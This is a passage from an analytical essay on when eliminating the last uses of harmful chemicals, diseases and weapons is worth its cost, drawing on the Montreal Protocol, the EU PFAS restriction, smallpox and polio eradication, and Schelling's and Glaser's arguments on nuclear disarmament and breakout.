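Governments can exempt the last uses that are expensive to eliminate and ban the rest. The Montreal Protocol did this with CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The original 1987 treaty only required countries to halve CFC use by the end of the century. As substitutes appeared, governments changed the target to zero, by 1996 for rich countries and by 2010 for developing ones. Rich countries also pay into a fund that covers the extra cost of switching for poorer ones.

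In 1992 the parties agreed on a test for exemptions. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and has no feasible alternative. Users must also have done what they reasonably can to limit emissions, and recycled or stockpiled supplies must be insufficient. A government applies for a stated quantity, a technical panel reviews the application, and the parties decide. The treaty's definition of production also leaves out chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals, so production can be zero under the treaty while factories still make chemicals for this purpose.

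The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug into the lungs. In the late 1990s inhalers took roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, about 1% of what the world had used for all purposes a decade earlier. Fifteen years of inhaler use at that rate would have equalled about two months of total CFC use at its peak. Other propellants existed, but companies had to reformulate and retest each drug to use them. An immediate ban would have prevented little CFC use and left many people without a medicine they needed to breathe.

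Even after the delay, the last step cost patients money. The United States ended sales of CFC inhalers containing albuterol, the most common asthma drug, at the end of 2008. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that the average amount insured patients paid per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, because patented inhalers had replaced cheap generic ones. Inhaler use fell only slightly. But keeping the exemption required someone to run a factory making medical-grade CFCs for a shrinking market, and inhaler makers worried that the remaining suppliers would close.

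Exempting essential uses resembles the textbook rule, since the most valuable uses continue. But officials decide which uses are essential by judging need, whereas a tax lets users reveal what they will pay, so a rich hobbyist can outbid a poor patient. The patient should win under an essential-use test, but the officials must rely on information from companies with an obvious reason to exaggerate how irreplaceable their products are.

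### PFAS

The European Union faces this problem on a much larger scale with PFAS, a family of about 10,000 synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease, withstand heat and hardly break down. Industry makes and uses more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors (2026) in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS*. In January 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting the manufacture and sale of all PFAS. The European Chemicals Agency received more than 5,600 comments on the proposal, de la Flor Tejero (2026) reports in *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*.

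The agency's risk committee adopted its opinion on the restriction in March 2026, and its socio-economic committee finished its review on 19 November, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The restriction is not yet law. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date, but the European Commission must first draft the text and put it to a committee vote.

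Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* describes the risk committee as favouring a full ban on scientific grounds and the socio-economic committee as favouring a ban with exemptions for particular uses. They differed because the risk committee looked at harm, while the socio-economic committee also looked at what users would lose. The socio-economic committee's chair, María Ottati, defended exemptions where an immediate ban would do more damage than good (AIHA, 2026).

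The cost of removing the last part varies widely between uses of PFAS. EU limits on PFAS in food packaging already applied (Houba, 2026, *EU packaging regulation enters into force*) while the agency's two committees were still weighing medical devices and semiconductors. In its draft opinion, the socio-economic committee also recommended a temporary exemption for every use in eight sectors, including military equipment, explosives, printing and industrial seals, because the two committees had not evaluated those sectors in detail. The countries behind the proposal had assessed them, but only after the first round of comments. An unfinished review is a weaker ground for an exemption than the one for inhalers, because PFAS may turn out to be easy to replace in some of these uses.

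Environmental groups want few exemptions, with strict time limits, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026). Companies have much less reason to look for a replacement if an exemption has no time limit. Even small remaining uses are a concern because PFAS, like carbon dioxide, accumulate, so a low rate of release keeps adding to the total. Huppe's *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* (2026) gives an estimate of €52–84 billion a year for PFAS-related healthcare costs in Europe. But that estimate covers exposure from all uses, including past ones, so it is a poor guide to how much harm the exempted uses would add.

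Regulators also have to police exemptions. The risk committee wants the companies that benefit from them to label products, write a management plan for each site and report their use. The socio-economic committee could not determine whether these measures were worth their cost, and it had doubts about enforcement. Those doubts look justified, since the auditors found that a third of member states do not check compliance with the PFAS restrictions already in force under chemicals law. Finding PFAS in a product is enough to establish a violation under a complete ban, but with exemptions the inspector must also find out what the product is for.

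### When zero ends a permanent cost

If a small legal use remains, governments have to keep paying for inspections, licences and clean-up. Reaching zero may end these costs, so the case for the last step depends on how its one-time cost compares with savings that recur every year.

Suppose that control costs c every year for ever, starting a year from now. At a discount rate of d, a payment due in one year is worth c/(1 + d) today, a payment due in two years is worth c/(1 + d)², and so on. Adding them all up gives

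c/(1 + d) + c/(1 + d)² + c/(1 + d)³ + … = c/d

A fund of c/d that earned interest at rate d would produce exactly c a year without shrinking, so it could pay for control for ever. If the residual use also does harm worth h a year, that harm has a present value of h/d. If K is the extra one-time cost of elimination, elimination pays when

K < c/d + h/d

If control costs $30 million a year and the remaining harm costs $20 million a year, the present values of avoiding them permanently at a 3% discount rate are $1 billion and $667 million. It is therefore worth spending up to about $1.67 billion extra to reach zero. At a discount rate of 7%, the limit falls to $714 million because distant savings count for less. If the savings start twenty years later, the limit at 3% is about $920 million.

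The rule also assumes that control would otherwise cost the same every year for ever. If the residual use is dying out anyway, and control costs and harm shrink by 5% a year, the denominator becomes d + 5%, and the limit at a discount rate of 3% is only $625 million. A government that treats temporary residual use as permanent will spend too much on eliminating it.

### Low control or eradication

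The rule is the basis for Barrett's claim that a disease that can be eradicated should be either eradicated or controlled only modestly. In *Optimal disease eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) derive this claim from a model of vaccination and find that, under special conditions, the choice is between eradicating the disease and not vaccinating at all.

The reason lies in how epidemics end. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, uses the standard measure R₀, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects only (1 − p)R₀ others. The disease dies out when this falls below one, which requires immunity of at least

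p = 1 − 1/R₀

A person with polio infects about 6 others when no one is immune (an R₀ of 6). Once more than about 83% of people are immune, each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and the virus dies out. Health workers therefore don't have to immunize the remaining 17%.

Now suppose that vaccinating 1% of the population costs 1 a year and that 83% coverage for ten years would eradicate the disease.

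| Policy | Yearly cost | Present value at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% coverage for ever | 10 | 333 |
| 82% coverage for ever | 82 | 2,733 |
| 83% coverage for ten years, then none | 83, then 0 | 708 |

Stopping at 82% saves 1 a year for a decade and then costs 82 a year forever. Any permanent coverage above about 21% costs more than eradication, even without counting the cost of the remaining illness. The serious alternative to eradication is low coverage. Coverage of 10% is cheaper than eradication if the remaining illness costs less than about 11 a year, which might be true of a mild disease.

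The argument depends on the last step being small. Barrett imagines a disease so tightly controlled that slightly more vaccination would eradicate it. If the campaign in the table cost four times as much, because the last infected districts were remote or at war, the present value of its cost would be 2,832, and permanent coverage of 82% could be the better policy for a severe disease. The argument can therefore fail if costs rise as cases approach zero, even when eradication is technically possible.

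In Barrett's model, the case for eradication is stronger for diseases with a high R₀. Epidemiologists usually regard diseases with a low R₀, such as smallpox, as the best candidates because fewer people need the vaccine. Barrett notes that a disease with a high R₀ also infects more people if it remains, so ending it has a greater benefit, which in his model outweighs the need to vaccinate more people. However, a model with a uniform cost per vaccination probably understates how hard it is to reach 95% of people rather than 80%.

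### Smallpox and polio

Barrett estimates that eradicating smallpox returned about $450 for every dollar spent, but he counts only the $100 million of international spending, not what poor countries spent themselves. Rich countries paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox in developing countries, so the total cost was probably nearer $300 million and the ratio nearer 150 to 1. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett gives a ratio of about 90 to 1. At any of these ratios, the benefits far exceeded the cost.

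But the smallpox ratio was calculated after eradication had succeeded, so it leaves out the chance of failure. Earlier attempts to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed. Forecasts for other diseases are less striking. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) reviewed 43 papers, one of which modelled malaria elimination in eight cases and found that the probability of saving money compared with control ranged from 0% to 42%. A country that eliminates malaria still has to guard against its return. Elimination would be unlikely to pay for itself, but it might still be worth funding because of the illness it prevents.

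Polio was supposed to be the next disease eradicated after smallpox. When the eradication campaign began in 1988, polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year. In 2004 Barrett reported that the campaign expected to stop the wild virus by about 2005. Ending vaccination after that would save the world $1.5 billion a year, which has a present value of $50 billion at a 3% discount rate. The campaign had cost about $3 billion by 2004 and was $130 million short of the funding it needed for the next two years.

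More than twenty years after that target date, the world is still not certified free of wild polio. Pakistan and Afghanistan together recorded 12 cases in 2023 and 99 in 2024. Total spending has passed $20 billion, and the campaign's current plan, for 2022 to 2029, has a budget of $6.9 billion. A 25-year delay cuts the value in 2004 of the expected saving from $50 billion to about $24 billion. That is still more than the roughly $17 billion spent since 2004, and it leaves out the paralysis that the campaign has prevented, but the margin is much smaller than for smallpox.

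Barrett rightly says that past spending is irrelevant to a decision made today. If another $7 billion will bring savings worth tens of billions, the polio campaign should continue. But the same reasoning was sound in 2004, when eradication seemed a year away. A campaign can pass this test every year and still end up costing far more than its supporters would have accepted at the start. The test is only as reliable as the estimate of the work that remains, and for polio that estimate has been wrong repeatedly.

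The savings have also been harder to achieve. Barrett's case for eradicating polio was conditional on ending vaccination with the live oral vaccine, which in rare cases mutates and starts outbreaks. In 2016 countries jointly withdrew the part of the vaccine that protects against type 2 poliovirus, which no longer existed in the wild. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus then grew and have paralysed more than 3,000 children. Health officials also plan to keep giving an injected vaccine for at least ten years after the oral one stops. If that becomes permanent, much of the $1.5 billion a year will never be saved.

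### Four situations between countries

Each country decides for itself, although the analysis so far has treated the world as a single decision-maker. Control and elimination give countries very different incentives.

When countries control a disease without eradicating it, one country's effort weakens another's incentive. If a neighbour vaccinates more people, fewer infections cross the border, and vaccinating at home becomes less worthwhile. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes. Barrett expects too little control everywhere as a result. A treaty to correct this would need enforcement, which the World Health Organization mostly cannot provide.

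Removing the last part can instead bring the largest saving, which comes only when every country has finished. Suppose ten countries will each gain $5 billion once a disease is gone everywhere and vaccination can stop. A country that eliminates it alone gains only $1 billion, because it must keep guarding against imported cases. Which of Barrett's four situations applies then depends on what elimination costs.

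| Cost of elimination | What happens |
|---|---|
| $6 billion for each country | The total cost of $60 billion exceeds the total gain of $50 billion, so control is the right outcome |
| $0.5 billion for each country | Every country eliminates the disease, whatever the others do |
| $3 billion for each country | Each country eliminates the disease only if it expects all the others to do so |
| $3 billion for nine countries, $8 billion for the tenth | The tenth refuses, so the other nine don't bother, although the world would gain $50 billion for $35 billion |

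When elimination costs every country $3 billion, countries face a coordination problem. Universal control and universal elimination are both stable, and every country prefers elimination. No one has to punish cheats, because a country that expects the others to finish will want to finish too. If elimination costs one country $8 billion, however, that country would lose $3 billion by doing what is best for the world, which is why Barrett calls this case a prisoner's dilemma. The other nine could pay it $4 billion and still be much better off.

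Such payments made sense for smallpox. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, worth about $5 billion, so it could have paid the entire international bill and received fifty times what it spent. India gained about as much as the United States, mostly from avoided illness, for an extra cost of about $17 million. Even so, the campaign nearly ran out of money. Barrett, citing the campaign's leader, D. A. Henderson, reports that cash donations totaled less than $200,000 a year in the first seven years. Each government may have been waiting for the others to pay, and no group of voters had much reason to lobby for the campaign.

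Measles may be closer to the fourth situation. Sicuri and colleagues describe an analysis in which much of the gain from eradication would go to rich countries, which could stop tracing and treating imported cases. Poorer countries would do much of the work and might not recover their costs.

The last country can be much more tempted to hold out over a technology than over a disease. No country gains from being the only one with smallpox, but the last producer of a banned chemical could capture the whole market, and the last country with nuclear weapons could threaten everyone else. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem for the chemicals it banned by restricting trade in them with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined. Barrett has argued elsewhere that these restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.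 No trade rule would do the same for weapons.

### A technology can be rebuilt

A disease that has gone everywhere cannot normally come back, and nobody misses it. Neither is true of most technologies. If users lose benefits worth b a year and the world must pay g a year to guard against a return, the rule becomes

K < (c + h − b − g)/d

In the earlier numerical example, c and h totaled $50 million a year, and it was worth spending up to $1.67 billion on elimination. If preventing the technology's return costs $25 million a year and the lost uses were worth $15 million a year, only $10 million a year remains and the limit falls to $333 million. If prevention costs $40 million a year, the total is negative, and elimination isn't worthwhile even if the last step is free.

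Eliminating a technology saves control costs only if preventing its return is cheaper than controlling its use. This should sometimes be the case. A simple ban on CFCs needs fewer officials than a system of quotas and exemptions, and scientists can measure the gases in the air, which is how they noticed illegal production of CFC-11. Smallpox is a less clear example of these savings than it was in 1980. In 2018 researchers in Canada reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Several governments keep stocks of smallpox vaccine, so the world still saves most of the cost of vaccination, but no longer all of it.

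Nuclear inspections might have to become more thorough as arsenals shrink. Ten hidden warheads would make little difference to a country facing 1,000 declared ones, but inspectors would need to be able to find them in a world that was supposed to have none.

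## Whether a technology that has been eliminated stays eliminated

Most technologies can come back after they are eliminated, but the rule for when elimination is worthwhile was based on the assumption that elimination is permanent. With weapons, the main worry is breakout, a rapid return to the banned technology by someone who kept the means to rebuild it.

Let s be the net yearly saving from having none of the technology, f the chance each year that it returns for good, and X the damage done by the return itself, such as a war or a scramble to catch up. At a discount rate of d, zero is worth

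(s − fX)/(d + f)

The chance that elimination has lasted shrinks by a fraction f every year, so f acts like an addition to the discount rate. In each year that elimination has lasted so far, the expected damage from a return is fX. In the last example of the previous section, s was $10 million a year, worth $333 million at a discount rate of 3%. If the chance of return is 2% a year, the value falls to $200 million even if the return does no damage. If the return does $500 million of damage, elimination is worth nothing, and if it does more, the world would have been better off keeping the technology under control. Temporary elimination can be well worth having if the technology's return does little damage. The argument over nuclear weapons is largely about whether their return would do much damage.

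### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling thought it was useful to define "having" the bomb by a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. A country that has built them before might need only weeks, because it still has the people, the laboratories and the knowledge. Dismantling every warhead means the country would need more time to have weapons again, but it could still build them.

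Hidden material shortens the time needed to rearm even further. Schelling noted that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator, and that water at the bottom of a well would hide its radiation. He expected any responsible government, even one with no plans to attack, to keep some for an emergency and to assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

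If a major war started or looked likely in a world without nuclear weapons, each government would expect its enemies to rebuild theirs, so it would rebuild as fast as it could. The first to finish could keep building while it bombed its rivals' laboratories, or threatened to bomb them unless its rivals let in teams to dismantle them. It could also strike the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Expecting this, governments would keep rebuilding plans and target lists ready even in peacetime, and each would be tempted to strike first. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," Schelling wrote. He allowed that rivals might agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection, though he didn't seem to expect it.

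No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but within six years one had invented, built and used them. Schelling counted about eight later wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. Governments had also spent decades learning to protect their weapons from surprise attack, so that nobody had to fire early for fear of losing them. Schelling would rather have kept a much smaller number of well-protected weapons than eliminate them all and face a race to rebuild.

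### Five hidden weapons

A hypothetical example shows how much more hidden weapons matter as arsenals shrink. In it, two countries are allowed the same number of weapons, all at known sites, but one secretly keeps five more. That country then uses its entire arsenal to attack the other's weapons, and each attacking weapon has an 80% chance of destroying its target.

| Weapons allowed to each country | Victim's weapons expected to survive if the attacker has hidden none | If the attacker has hidden five | Chance that none survive if the attacker has hidden five |
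|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 99 | about 0% |
| 50 | 10 | 9 | about 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0 | no attack possible | 0 | 100% |

If two countries have 500 weapons each, five extra weapons are useless to a country that cheats. If they have five each, the extra five raise the cheat's chance of completely disarming the other country from 33% to 82%. Those odds assume that the cheat knows where the other country's weapons are. If they were on a submarine that nobody could find, all five would survive and the cheat would gain very little. If both countries are supposed to have none, the cheat has a monopoly without firing anything.

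The political scientist Charles Glaser developed this argument in *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited*, a chapter of *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus* (edited by Michael May, 2008). Glaser doubted that inspectors could ever rule out a handful of hidden weapons. In the early 1990s, American estimates of the number of Russian warheads were uncertain by about 5,000. Governments don't even know exactly how much bomb material they have made themselves. Glaser cites Steve Fetter's estimate that this uncertainty is about 5%. In the mid-1990s, that was enough material for about 5,000 American or Russian weapons, about 100 British, French or Chinese ones, and about five Israeli or Indian ones.

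Even if no country has kept anything hidden, one might win the race to rebuild. According to Glaser, the danger would be smaller if rivals needed the same amount of time to rebuild, preferably a long time, could detect each other's preparations quickly, and had facilities that could survive an attack. Suppose that two countries each need eight weeks to build a first weapon and can then build one a week. If one starts secretly and the other takes four weeks to notice and respond, the first will have about four weapons before the second has any. If the first weapon takes a year and later ones take a month each, the same delay gives a lead of only about one weapon, and the other country has 48 weeks to stop the project.

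Glaser concluded that the United States should aim for somewhere between many tens and a couple of hundred warheads, and stop there. A war with so few would do much less damage than one with today's arsenals, and a country with some weapons that can survive an attack needn't panic over a rumour that its rival has hidden a few. But the strategist Herman Kahn had warned in *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (1984) that nuclear war could become more plausible if the superpowers' forces were cut until they were very small and vulnerable. The worst place to stop may therefore be just above zero, with a few weapons in known locations.

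Glaser also argued that if the major powers trusted each other enough to give up all their nuclear weapons, they would already be safe from nuclear war with each other, so disarming would add nothing. But friendly countries can still have accidents, false alarms and thefts, which disarming could help prevent. Britain and France have no reason to fight, for example, but a terrorist could steal a French warhead.

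### The replies to Schelling

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Bollfrass (2009) accepted that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm but denied that it would rush to carry it out. Leaders would weigh the consequences, including a conventional attack by the countries enforcing the ban. He also thought that Schelling overrated what a few bombs can do. Following the writer Ward Wilson, he argued that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, General Sherman burned Atlanta, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded.

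The point about costs is good, but the one about cities seems too confident. A government with no nuclear weapons might well give up a disputed island rather than lose three cities, and such coercion doesn't require winning a war. Japan surrendered six days after the bombing of Nagasaki, although historians still debate how much the bombs contributed.

A usable arsenal is also much harder to hide than plutonium. Guards have to protect the material from thieves, engineers have to practise building weapons, and crews need missiles or aircraft to deliver them. Inspectors could notice this activity, and they would have far more access than they do now, since no government would give up its last weapons without it. Schelling himself thought that a whistle-blower was the only serious threat to a hidden stock. A government could perhaps trust half a dozen officials with a secret freezer, but a team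 able to win a rebuilding race would include many more people who might talk. Bollfrass went further and claimed that only the United States and Russia could hide enough to matter, but Fetter's estimate of 100 weapons' worth of uncertainty for Britain, France and China suggests that those countries could too.

Rebuilding also takes time. A missile flies between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, so a president warned of an attack has minutes to decide whether the warning is real. Even a fast race to rebuild would leave weeks for inspections, threats and bargaining. But that time might shrink. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, points out in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* that countries would have a strong reason to compete over how quickly they could rebuild.

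Some supporters of disarmament want countries to keep this ability openly. In 1984 the journalist Jonathan Schell proposed "weaponless deterrence", in which the former nuclear powers would keep the factories and staff to rebuild within weeks, so that anyone who cheated would soon face nuclear-armed opponents. Perkovich and Acton (2009), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, describe the difficulties with this proposal. Inspectors would have to visit the factories, and their visits would reveal where to bomb. A government might also start rebuilding during a crisis just to show resolve, and frighten its rival into doing the same. For such reasons the former British defence official Michael Quinlan preferred a few modest arsenals. He thought it imprudent to count on the worldwide wisdom that weaponless deterrence would require. Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*,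 replied that a world of many nuclear arsenals needs that wisdom even more, and that mistakes would do less damage in a world without nuclear weapons.

Sagan also expected governments to enforce a complete ban more firmly than they enforce today's rules. Leaders with large arsenals can tell themselves that they will deter any new nuclear state, but without those arsenals they would find even one cheat alarming and have more reason to act together. Sagan credits this argument to Glaser, who accepts it but still thinks eliminating nuclear weapons is too risky. Governments do sometimes act under the present rules, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It is less clear who would bomb nuclear sites in Russia or China. Both countries can veto action by the UN Security Council, and Perkovich and Acton think any enforcement requires the major powers to cooperate.

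Another objection is that Schelling imagined the world of 2009 without nuclear weapons but otherwise unchanged. Governments that thought a major war likely would never give up their last weapons. Perkovich and Acton, in *What's Next?*, report Harald Müller's argument that each step in disarmament changes the conditions for the next. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1986 to let foreign observers watch its military exercises, nobody predicted that the process would end in German unification. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* makes a related criticism, that Schelling's work in general relied on an oversimplified history of arms races and surprise attacks.

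Müller's point makes Schelling's story less likely at the moment when countries reach zero, but it is less reassuring about the decades that follow, because relations that improved before disarmament can worsen afterward. Glaser argues that zero would make governments more nervous about every small quarrel, since a slight military change could matter a great deal.

Finally, the danger in a disarmed world has to be weighed against the danger today. Schelling thought in 2009 that little could disturb the quiet relations between the recognised nuclear powers. Since then, Russia has invaded Ukraine and repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons, and China has greatly enlarged its arsenal. Suppose that in a disarmed world a major war would start once every 50 years on average, and that one in five such wars would lead to nuclear use. The yearly chance of nuclear use would then be 0.4%. If the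 chance today is 0.5%, nuclear use is about equally likely in both worlds, but the disarmed world would have a few hastily built bombs rather than thousands. However, if nuclear weapons are what has prevented another world war, as the former Pentagon official Frank Miller believes, disarmament could lead to tens of millions of deaths even if no nuclear weapon were used.

Nobody can measure these chances well enough to settle the matter. Schelling's argument against abolishing the last weapons while the major powers distrust each other seems strong, but it doesn't support keeping thousands, and he didn't claim that it did. The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar suggested cutting the worldwide total to a few hundred weapons and giving them a much smaller role, which he thought would bring many of the benefits of zero without the alleged risks. Even some people who took abolition seriously in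 2009 have since changed their emphasis. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment book that Perkovich co-wrote accepts deterrence as a reality and looks for ways to make nuclear use less likely, rather than focusing only on the number of weapons.

### Why "none" can be easier to keep than "some"

Schelling also made a well-known argument for zero. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas, and neither used it on the battlefield against the other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) asked why they had settled on no gas at all, rather than allowing it only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Enemies who can hardly talk to each other are unlikely to arrive at the same complicated rule, and "no gas" was the one rule that each could expect the other to think of. Once some gas is allowed, people have to settle how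 much, where and against whom, and every unclear case may look like the start of something worse.

Schelling applied the same idea to nuclear tests in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, also written in 1960. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing for some time without a treaty. He expected a halt to all tests to last longer than a halt to tests of certain sizes or at certain heights, because each side could tell what the other was doing and neither could gradually weaken the rule through doubtful cases. A clear rule prevents misunderstandings but can't stop a government that has decided to break it, and the halt collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing.

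Schelling's two arguments are consistent, because elimination is easiest to maintain when outsiders can see a small breach and the breach gains little. The gas rule concerned use, which the enemy would notice at once, and a few gas shells would not have won the war. Schelling worried about nuclear disarmament because a government can hide the bombs it possesses, and even a few might be decisive. Perkovich and Acton rightly observe that CFCs cannot be "disinvented" either and that the world has banned them with great benefit, but a secret CFC factory doesn't allow its owner to threaten anyone the way hidden bombs might.

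### Seeing a breach

Banning a technology completely can make violations easier to detect, as the CFC ban shows. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, once a common ingredient of insulating foam, since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of the gas in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China closed illegal factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

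If China had still had a legal quota of 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11, scientists would have had to show that its factories had exceeded it. Because reported production was near zero, any sign of substantial new production was suspicious. Even so, scientists took about six years to establish the breach. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks substantial amounts of CFC-11, and they had to rule out faster leakage as the explanation. A ban makes cheating easier to detect only when the remaining legal sources of emissions are small or well understood.

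Nuclear test bans allow a more direct comparison. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Seismologists had to check compliance by estimating the size of each explosion from the shock waves it sent through the ground. If their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, an explosion measured at 200 kilotons might have been anything from 100 to 400. The rock under the main Soviet site also carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so estimates based on American tests made Soviet tests look too big. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists disagreed. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two countries agreed to take measurements at each other's test sites.

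Under a complete ban on nuclear tests, inspectors only have to show that a nuclear explosion took place. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although it was smaller than a kiloton. The treaty has never entered into force, but North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear test explosion this century.

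Under a complete ban, countries still argue about compliance, but over explosions too small to detect reliably. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020, which China denied. A country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so the monitoring network cannot prove that nothing happened. These explosions are much smaller than the ones disputed under the 150-kiloton limit, and a country learns less from tests that small. Hidden warheads produce no signal comparable to the shock wave or gas that can reveal a test.

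### Can a technology be forgotten?

Breakout would be slower if people lost the ability to build the technology. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that this could happen. Much of what weapons builders know is tacit knowledge, which they learn from practice and each other and cannot fully write down. A designer has to judge whether a small change will matter, and a machinist has to know how a difficult metal behaves under the tool. If a generation retired without training successors, the next would have to rediscover part of the craft, even with all the documents.

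Some historical evidence suggests that a technology can be hard to reproduce even for people who have detailed information about it or have worked on it before. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies at Los Alamos, and British scientists had worked there, yet both countries took years to build a bomb. After the United States stopped making Fogbank, a warhead material, staff left and records proved incomplete, and it took years to make the material properly again. Engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important.

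Perkovich and Acton infer that the most dangerous period might last only until the last weapons builders die. Governments could shorten it if they stopped hiring new builders some years before disarming. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Ritchie treats a weapons programme as a network of materials, institutions and beliefs as well as skills, and argues that governments can make disarmament harder to reverse by taking the whole network apart.

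Forgetting how to build nuclear weapons probably wouldn't make a return to them impossible. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a design that experts judged workable. They didn't have to build it, so the experiment doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about manufacturing. But the simplest type of uranium bomb needs less skill than a modern warhead, and the United States used one on Hiroshima without testing the design first. Countries with nuclear power would also keep training nuclear engineers, and some would keep enriching uranium. Forgetting would probably lengthen a return from weeks to months or years, which in Glaser's terms is still a large gain because it gives others more time to respond.

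Letting skills die out also conflicts with weaponless deterrence, which requires a trained team ready to rebuild. In New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford lists the loss of knowledge and the gradual decay of the programme among the main difficulties of keeping such a team. The decay might also be uneven, and a country whose team stayed skilled while its rivals' teams declined would have the advantage that Schelling feared.

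### Recent bans and limits

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed or destroyed. International investigators found that the Syrian government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. It had evidently kept or rebuilt some of its capacity, as Schelling would have expected. But the attack didn't start an arms race. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase, no neighbour is known to have rebuilt a chemical arsenal in response, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Chemical weapons are much less decisive than nuclear ones, so this is only weak evidence about what would follow a nuclear breakout.

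The 1997 landmine treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines completely, has had a different problem. No member left for more than 25 years, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty, and in 2025 officials there and in Lithuania were planning to start production again. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

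These countries left the ban openly, with six months' notice, rather than secretly violating it. About 160 members remain, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The ban drew a clear line between some mines and none, but that wasn't enough to keep these countries in, because Russia, the country they feared, had never given up its mines.

A withdrawal clause makes a treaty easier for governments to join, but also easier to leave. The 1925 protocol against using poison gas has no such clause. Perkovich and Acton doubt that governments would accept a ban on nuclear weapons without one, and suggest allowing withdrawal only under strict conditions and never for a country that inspectors have caught cheating. A bar on cheats withdrawing would not have kept Finland in the landmine treaty, because Finland was not cheating.

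Limits have not lasted any better than elimination. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, which left the two largest arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in more than half a century. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. A new treaty would have to deal with China's growing arsenal and with the short-range and stored warheads that New START left out, so negotiators have much more to disagree about than if the only question were whether a country has any weapons.

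Even a complete ban can leave room for disagreement about compliance if it covers only one type of weapon. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that broke the ban. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, which would put it outside the ban.

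## How users and producers get around bans and limits

Most bans and limits apply to companies and ordinary people, who evade them for profit or because they want the product. Smokers buy from smugglers or draw harder on weaker cigarettes, and manufacturers replace a banned chemical with a similar one. These responses can cancel much of the benefit of a ban or a limit.

### Use times harm per use

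Drug policy researchers analyse these responses with an identity that Caulkins (2002), in *Law Enforcement's Role in a Harm Reduction Regime*, writes as

total harm = total use × average harm per use

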